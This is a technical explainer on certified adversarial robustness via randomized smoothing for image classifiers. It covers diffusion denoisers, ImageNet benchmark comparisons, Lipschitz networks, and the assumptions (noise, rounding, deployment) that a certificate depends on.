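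### Putting a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier

We can remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier, instead of training the classifier to handle noise. Salman et al. (2020) proposed this method, called denoised smoothing. For each draw, the procedure adds noise to x, runs a denoiser on the result and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. CERTIFY then processes the votes as usual.

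The theorem permits this because it places no conditions on f. The denoiser and the classifier together form one function from a noisy image to a class, so the pair can serve as f. The certificate requires no proof that the denoiser works well. If the denoiser fails, the votes spread across classes and the radius shrinks. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of the whole pair, so the classifier alone remains as fragile as before.

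The denoiser must run after the noise is added. If it ran on x first, it might turn a small perturbation into a larger one. The two noise clouds would then be further apart than the proof assumes, and the radius would apply to changes in the denoised image, not in the input.

The 2020 denoisers were trained for this task, either to reproduce the original pixels or to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The second aim worked better, but certified accuracy on ImageNet was still only 33% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% from noise training.

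Carlini and colleagues got much better results by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. During training, they receive images in the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t depends on the step t, and they learn to recover x. (This α_t has nothing to do with the failure probability α.) Smoothing produces x plus noise of size σ, so Carlini and colleagues find the step that has the same ratio of noise to image:

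(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².

The method multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the denoiser at step t and classifies the output. The diffusion model takes pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance compared with the usual 0–1 scale. Noise with σ = 0.5 therefore becomes σ = 1, which gives α_t = 0.5. The radius is also doubled, so the method halves it before reporting it.

Carlini and colleagues run only one denoising step, whereas an image generator would run hundreds. Each step includes an estimate of the fully clean image, and they use the first one. This saves time, and they found that it also improves accuracy. The first step has all the available information about x, and each later step adds fresh noise that can only destroy some of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra denoising steps lower accuracy on unaltered images.

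The method certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, using 10,000 draws per image and a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. The best earlier result was 57%. Neither model needed further training, and a user can change σ by choosing another diffusion step. Much of the gain depends on the classifier, though. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with a smaller classifier, which had 81.35% accuracy on ordinary images, and certified 61.0% at the same radius.

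The advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues' method certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Part of the gap comes from using fewer draws. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows at most three dissenting votes in 10,000 draws, but about 100 in the 100,000 draws that earlier methods used.

Hedayatnia and colleagues identify another cause: the denoised image doesn't exactly match the original. It equals x plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so the difference tends to grow with σ. The classifier then receives images unlike those it learned from. Training it on denoised images helps, and Hedayatnia and colleagues also choose the noise adversarially. They start from a random draw, take a gradient step that increases the classifier's error on the denoised image, and train on the result. This training changes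 the classifier, so someone who can only query it can't use the method.

### The best certified accuracies on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy for the main ways of preparing the base model. Each figure uses the best σ for that radius among the noise levels tested.

| Base model | Draws | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
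| Adversarial training (2019) | 100,000 | 56% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Single network, Lei and colleagues | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Denoiser and retrained classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, using α = 0.001, with σ = 0.5 for radii up to 1.5 and σ = 1 beyond that. They tested only 100 images, so their 74% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points and isn't clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The evidence is stronger at larger radii, where the gaps are wider. Hedayatnia and colleagues also ran the older method themselves with the same classifier, which strengthens the comparison. At radius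 3, they certified 13% of images with the original classifier, 22% after training it on randomly denoised images and 29% after training it on adversarial ones.

Lei and colleagues replace the denoiser and the classifier with a single network. They first train it to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. They then train it separately for each σ on labelled noisy images. They tested 500 images with α = 0.001 and σ up to 1. Each draw needs only one pass through one network, so a smaller version took 6 seconds per image for 10,000 draws, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for the diffusion denoiser. A method that used several denoising steps and a vote over five denoised versions took more than 52 minutes. It certified 64.6% of images at radius 0.5 but did worse than the one-step denoiser at radius 1.

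Diffusion-based methods still appear to be ahead. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster and beats every ImageNet result in its comparison except those obtained with diffusion models.

### How smoothing compares with deterministic methods

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare ordinary smoothing with LiResNet, a Lipschitz network from 2023, in their paper on ProxC. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, a ResNet smoothed with σ = 0.5 reached a certified accuracy of 56.1% using 2,000 passes per image, while LiResNet reached 35.0% with one pass. Hu and colleagues have since raised the Lipschitz result to 41.2% with LipNeXt, so the 2023 figure understates what deterministic methods can do.

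Smoothing papers seldom report results at a radius as small as 0.14. But every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.14, so their results at 0.5 are lower bounds for the comparison.

| Method | Passes per image | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 1 | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 1 | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues | 2,000 | 56.1% | – |
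| Smoothed ResNet-50, Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | at least 49% | 37% |
| Smoothed denoiser and classifier, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | at least 71.1% | 54.3% |

Smoothing is ahead at both radii, even with a network from 2019. The architectures differ a great deal, but size doesn't explain the gap, since LipNeXt has two billion parameters and the diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used have about 860 million combined. Training data explains some of the gap, because their models were trained on additional images and this version of LipNeXt was not. But the ResNet-50 wasn't trained on additional images either, and it was still well ahead at radius 1.

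A fairer test would smooth the same architecture that the deterministic method uses. Cohen and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network to compare smoothing with a 2018 method that trains networks to have tight provable bounds. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attribute the difference to the training for tight bounds, which restricts a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero, while smoothing doesn't restrict its base classifier in this way.

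Lipschitz networks are more competitive with smoothing on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, at least at small radii. The best LipNeXt model certifies 81.7% of images at radius 0.14. Using smoothing with a retrained classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at 0.25, so their figure at 0.14 must be at least that high, and either method could be ahead there. LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% at 0.42, whereas smoothing certifies 65.5% even at 0.5.

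Unlike a smoothing certificate, a Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, so it has no failure probability. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy images. The second claim is overstated, because lowering α from 0.001 to one in ten million requires only about 2.3 times as many images to keep the same maximum radius.

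Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger. A smoothed classifier needs many passes even for a prediction without a certificate, while a Lipschitz network produces both the prediction and the certificate in one pass. The pass counts exaggerate the difference, because one pass through a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters takes far more computation than one through a ResNet-50. But a system that must certify every input within a fraction of a second may have to use a Lipschitz network, despite its lower certified accuracy.

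## Checking the assumptions before relying on a certificate

CERTIFY returns a radius whether or not the conditions of the smoothing theorem hold. The theorem assumes that the system in use runs g, that the attacker stays inside the ball, that the noise is independent and Gaussian, and that the computer adds it without rounding. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the radius may be wrong too, and the output won't show it.

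### Running g in the deployed system

If an operator certifies the smoothed classifier g but deploys the base classifier f, the certificate doesn't apply to f, which remains as easy to attack as before. Deploying f is tempting because g takes much more computation to run. An operator can safely avoid most of that computation by certifying a test set once and then running only the vote on new inputs, but skipping the vote as well removes the protection.

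An attacker can also bypass g if the system handles abstentions by running f once whenever the vote is too close to call. The attacker can force abstentions even inside the certified radius, and so make the system use f instead. It is safer to treat an abstention as a refusal and either pass the input to a person or take the most cautious action available.

The tester can find out which classifier is running by sending the deployed system inputs on which f and g disagree. These are easy to find, because CERTIFY already produces g's likely answer for each test input, and getting f's answer takes one more pass.

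The tester also needs to know how the system processes an input before adding noise. If the system first doubles the contrast of an image, it also doubles the length of any perturbation, so a radius of 0.6 for the processed image is only 0.3 for the original.

The base classifier must also apply the same rule to every noisy copy. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards. CERTIFY would finish before the switch and issue a false certificate. A more likely cause of inconsistent labels is batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales its values using averages. If left in training mode, it computes those averages from the images in the current batch, so the label of one noisy copy depends on the others. Rerunning the same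 noisy copies in a different order and in different batches would reveal this. Retraining or updating f produces a new base classifier, which needs new certificates.

Critics of a certificate also need to distinguish f from g. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the successful attacks on smoothed classifiers reported in a 2022 paper. The attack apparently counted a simple majority of noisy votes as proof that g had changed its answer. If f returns class A on 51% of the noisy copies at some point, g returns A there, but a vote over 100 draws goes to B more than a third of the time. An attack that tries many perturbations will soon find such a vote by chance. To refute a certificate, the attacker has to fix the perturbation first and then use fresh draws and a confidence bound to show that another class is ahead.

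Switching from f to g can also change what a system outputs in ordinary use. A majority vote always returns a class that f gave at least once, but smoothing for regression, where the output is a number or a path, usually averages the outputs. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts an oncoming car will either turn across a junction at once or wait. No driver would take the average of those two paths. The paper's method groups similar predictions and smooths each group separately. In a test on controlling a small drone, it reduced collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. Because smoothing can change the output, g has to be tested for accuracy even when f has already passed.

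### Changes that fall outside the ball

A certificate guarantees nothing outside its ball, and some changes that people would call small lie far outside it. A sticker of 22 × 22 pixels covers about 1% of the 224 × 224 photograph. If it changes each of its 1,452 colour values by 0.5, the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √1,452, or about 19, while the ImageNet results above stop at a radius of 3.

Moving the whole photograph sideways by one pixel is harder to see than the sticker, but the change can be just as long. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, the shift's length is about 0.05 × 388, which is again about 19. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates for ordinary norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts for this reason. Such changes need their own certificates, like those TSS produces for rotation.

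A mismatch between norms causes similar trouble. Cullen and colleagues give a general conversion. A radius r in the ℓp norm covers an attacker limited in the ℓq norm only up to

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)).

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees only a radius of r/√d against an ℓ∞ attacker, where d is the number of input features. Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a weak guarantee. A certified ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers changes of up to about 0.03 in every feature at once, but the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is also only about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single feature.

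An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden trigger in f, and the certificates for the resulting g may still all be true. They guarantee only that small changes to the input will not change g's answer, and a trigger such as a visible sticker is a larger change.

Checking that an attacker's changes would fall within the certified radius doesn't require the network. The user lists the changes an attacker could realistically make, applies them to real inputs and measures their length in the certified norm. If any of them is longer than the radius, the user needs a different certificate or another safeguard, such as controlling who can submit inputs.

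### Noise that is Gaussian, independent and unpredictable

The radius formula multiplies Φ⁻¹(p_A) by σ, so the added noise must have the same σ. Suppose a scaling error makes the program add noise with σ = 0.4 when the formula uses 0.5. If f returns the top class on 90% of the copies, the program reports a radius of 0.64 when the correct figure is 0.51.

The noise must also be independent across features. If a program draws one random number per pixel and adds it to the red, green and blue values alike, every noisy copy of x keeps the original differences between the colours. If an attacker then changes only the red values, the noisy copies of the altered image have different colour differences, so none of them could also be a noisy copy of x. The proof depends on overlap between the two sets of possible copies, so it gives no guarantee against this attacker, even though the vote at x looks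 normal.

The tester can expose both mistakes by subtracting x from the array right after the program adds noise. The tester can then measure the standard deviation of what remains, look for correlations across features and across draws, and compare the distribution with a bell curve.

Deliberate tampering is harder to find. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that an attacker who controls the random-number generator can misstate certified radii by a factor of up to 81, while the generator still passes the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. The paper recommends running several tests on about 100,000 samples of the Gaussian numbers themselves, since no single test caught every problem. A cryptographically secure generator helps because no efficient test can tell its output from true random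 bits. But the program still has to turn those bits into Gaussian numbers, and that step needs a separate check.

Fresh noise matters for a different reason in deployment than in a laboratory. Voráček and Hein point out that a team certifying a fixed test set can draw one set of 100,000 noise vectors and use it for every image. Each certificate keeps its failure probability α, because nobody chose the images with that noise in mind. With 10,000 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is therefore still at most ten. But the failures are no longer independent, so a large number of them is harder to rule out. With separate draws, the chance of more than 21 false certificates was below 0.1%, whereas with shared draws the only general limit on that chance is 10/22, or 45%. A team that reuses noise should therefore not claim the 0.1% figure.

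If a deployed system used the same noise for every query, an attacker who learned that noise could look for a perturbation that makes f misclassify those particular noisy copies, even where g is constant. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that the system draws new noise for every query and that the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the perturbation. The attacker may know everything else, including the network's weights. So the operator must make sure that nobody can predict the next seed, but doesn't need to keep any one seed secret for ever. Fixing the seed in the code makes experiments repeatable and is good practice in research, but it breaks the assumption in deployment.

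### Rounding can produce false certificates

The theorem assumes exact addition of real numbers, but a computer rounds every sum. The rounding errors on pixel values are around 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the usual choice for neural networks, and around 10⁻⁴ in half precision. Voráček and Hein showed that these errors, though tiny compared with a radius of 0.5, can make a certificate completely wrong, because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that responds to the last digits of its input.

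On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of −4.88 to 5.00 gives 0.12, and adding noise of −4.87 gives 0.13. No three-digit number lies between those two noise values, so a noisy copy of 5.00 can never equal 0.123, whereas a noisy copy of 0 equals 0.123 when the noise is 0.123. The last digit of a noisy value can therefore reveal which number the computer started from.

A short formula can detect this. For a chosen number a, let f return class 1 if the computer finds that

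(x − a) + a = x,

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation is always true. On the three-digit computer with a = 5.00 and x = 0.123, the subtraction gives −4.877, which rounds to −4.88, and adding 5.00 gives 0.12. The equation fails, so f returns class 0. For x = 0.12, which is a possible noisy copy of 5.00, it holds.

Voráček and Hein ran this classifier on an ordinary computer with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. At a, it assigned class 1 to essentially all of the 100,000 noisy copies, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gave a certified radius of 1.9. (A simpler, looser bound gave 1.26.) At 0, it assigned class 1 to only 46% of the noisy copies, so g returns class 0 there. But 0 is 0.82 away from a, inside the ball where the certificate guarantees class 1.

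The same trick works on images if f applies the test to every feature and returns class 1 only when all of them pass. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein could certify a radius of 3.81 around any CIFAR-10 image they built into f. Raising 512 randomly chosen features by one intensity level, an ℓ2 change of less than 0.09, changed the class g returned.

Voráček and Hein then built a two-class classifier that stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and uses the rounding test to detect noisy copies of them. Its certified accuracy on those images is 100% at a radius of 3, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test set could attach such a detector to a normal network and pass an audit. They compare this to the car makers whose engines detected an emissions test.

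The theorem fails here because the noisy copies of the two images barely overlap. For σ = 1 and almost any pixel value, Voráček and Hein found a second value, at most two levels away, such that at least 1% of the first value's noisy copies could not have come from the second. Perhaps half of the 3,072 features are bright enough for this to work, so the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most 0.99^1,536, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even 100,000 copies would probably not include one that could have come from either image.

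There is no reason to expect ordinary networks to respond to such tiny differences, and no evidence that they do. Voráček and Hein compared standard certificates with sound ones for several published networks and found almost no difference. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, both methods gave a certified accuracy of 33.8% at radius 1. The practical risk therefore comes mainly from someone who builds a classifier to cheat, although results from a few networks don't prove that every certificate produced in good faith is safe.

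### Drawing the noise in whole numbers

The sound procedure applies to images because their pixels already take whole-number levels from 0 to 255. It makes the noisy pixels whole numbers too, as follows:

1. Define the base classifier as a rounding step followed by f, so that f sees only whole-number levels.
2. Calculate in advance, with as many digits as necessary, the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to each whole number. With σ = 0.5, which is 127.5 levels, it rounds to zero about 0.31% of the time.
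3. Store these probabilities as a table of boundaries between 0 and 2⁶⁴.
4. For each feature, draw a random whole number in that range, find the interval it falls in, and add the corresponding noise to the pixel's level.
5. If the random number lands exactly on a boundary, where a rounding error in the table could matter, count that noisy copy as a vote against the top class.

Adding whole numbers of this size is exact, so the noisy copy has no low digits that could be used to tell which input it came from. The procedure also avoids errors in Gaussian sampling software, because it never generates a real-valued Gaussian number. Its only remaining assumption about randomness is a supply of fair random bits. On the one-feature example, it certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the class change at 0.82.

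The extra computing time depends on whether images can share the same noise. When Voráček and Hein used one set of draws for a whole test set, the time per CIFAR-10 image rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, and the time per ImageNet image, with 10,000 draws, rose from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds. With new noise for each image, the times rose to 31.7 and 129 seconds. Voráček and Hein attribute this increase to implementation. Until someone writes a faster version, the extra time is negligible only when certifying a fixed test set, not in a deployed system that needs fresh noise for every query.

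If measurements such as blood pressure do not come in whole-number steps, the user can certify the nearest point on a fine grid and subtract the distance to that point from the certified radius. With 3,072 features and a grid spacing of 0.001, this distance is at most 0.028.

### Rounding inside the network

Rounding is also a problem for verifiers that analyse the network, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. Many allow for rounding in their own calculations, so what they prove about the network as a mathematical formula is true. But the computer that runs the network doesn't evaluate that formula exactly. It rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. On the three-digit computer, 5.00 + 0.004 − 5.00 gives 0, but 5.00 − 5.00 + 0.004 gives 0.004. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software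 and the number of inputs in a batch.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour changed with the precision or the order of the arithmetic. Each missed the harmful behaviour in at least two tests. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs detailed knowledge of the machine that will run the network. If that machine always adds in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules can produce a sound bound. If the order varies, the problem becomes much harder, and the paper offers no solution.

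Rounding inside f is less of a problem for smoothing, because the theorem holds however f computes its class. But the votes must come from the same f that the deployed system runs. A team that collects votes in single precision on a graphics card and then ships a half-precision version for a phone has certified a slightly different classifier from the one it ships. For both approaches, the remedy is to certify the network on the hardware, software and precision it will use in deployment.

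### A constant answer can still be wrong

If all of these conditions hold, the certificate proves that g gives the same answer throughout the ball, but that answer may be wrong. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues made this their main argument against treating certificates as evidence of security. They imagine a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34, even though the classifier has learned nothing.

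Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier scores poorly on it. With ten equally common classes, that classifier certifies 100% of inputs but has a certified accuracy of 10%. Real systems have a smaller gap between the two figures. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, it certified 70.1% of the images but only 56.1% correctly, so a fifth of the certified answers were wrong without any attack. Some papers, including Voráček and Hein's, define a certificate to require the correct label. That works on a test set, but the correct label isn't available when a system is in use.

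A large radius can guarantee a mistake. If two patients with different diagnoses have records only 0.4 apart, and g has a true certificate of radius 0.5 at one of them, g must give both the same diagnosis, so at least one is wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little to the user without knowing roughly how far apart the data lie. The user could estimate this by measuring the distance between the closest test inputs with different labels.

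Cullen and colleagues' second objection concerns inputs that an attacker has already altered. The system receives x + δ instead of x, and calculates the certificate for x + δ. If g gives a wrong answer there by a wide margin, that answer still gets a certificate. They conclude that a certificate cannot be used to tell a clean input from an attacked one, and that the only reliable signal is the absence of a certificate.

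The work on ProxC starts from a good reply to this. Let R′ be the radius certified at the received input x + δ. If δ is shorter than R′, the clean input x lies inside the certified ball, so g gives x the same class and the attack has failed. An adversarial example with a certified radius of 0.5 must therefore lie at least 0.5 from the clean input.

Suppose the clean input has a certified radius R, and the attacked input has a certified radius R′ for a different class. The two certified balls cannot overlap, so the attacker must have moved the input by at least R + R′. With radii of 0.64 and 0.5, that is at least 1.14.

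If the attacker can move an input by less than r, a user who accepts answers only when the radius certified at the received input is at least r gets the answers g would have given without the attack, apart from the failure probability α. The user never has to work out whether an attack took place. When attacks aren't symmetric, the certificate must cover the changes that lead from the received input back to the original. If the attacker can insert words into a text, for example, the certificate at the received text must cover deleting them.

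So the reply answers the objection that attacked inputs can carry certificates, but only for attackers who stay within the limit. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed that attackers can obtain certificates for adversarial examples by making changes with a large norm. The reply also doesn't guarantee that g's answer on the clean input is correct.

The rule also makes refusals easier to provoke. An attacker who moves an input by up to r can reduce its certified radius by as much as r, so an input is sure to pass the check after an attack only if its clean radius was at least about 2r. Certified accuracy at 0.5 on clean images therefore overstates how many correct answers would still pass a check at 0.5 after an attack. The safe figure to use is certified accuracy at radius 1, which was 37% for the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 0.5.

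Cullen and colleagues' third objection is that certificates can help attackers. In the earlier *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that attacks using certificates could find smaller adversarial changes than comparable attacks, and they advised owners to keep certificates confidential. The certificates remain true, since these changes lie outside the certified balls, but a public service has reason not to return a radius with each answer. Publishing certified accuracy for a whole test set reveals much less.

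They also accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other protections. No proof can settle this concern, because it is about how people read certificates, though precise reporting can reduce the risk.

### What to report with a certificate

A reader can judge a smoothing certificate only if its publisher states:

- the classifier it covers, including the version of f, any processing before the noise, and whether the deployed system runs g;
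- the norm, and the features that the attacker may change;
- the radius, with the scale of the features, and the certified accuracy at that radius;
- σ, and whether it is the same for every input;
- n, the number of noisy copies per input, and whether different inputs shared the same noise;
- α, and whether it limits the chance of a false certificate for each input or the share of false approvals over many inputs;
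- the abstention rate, and what the system does when it abstains;
- the arithmetic, meaning the precision, hardware and software used, and how the program generated and added the noise.
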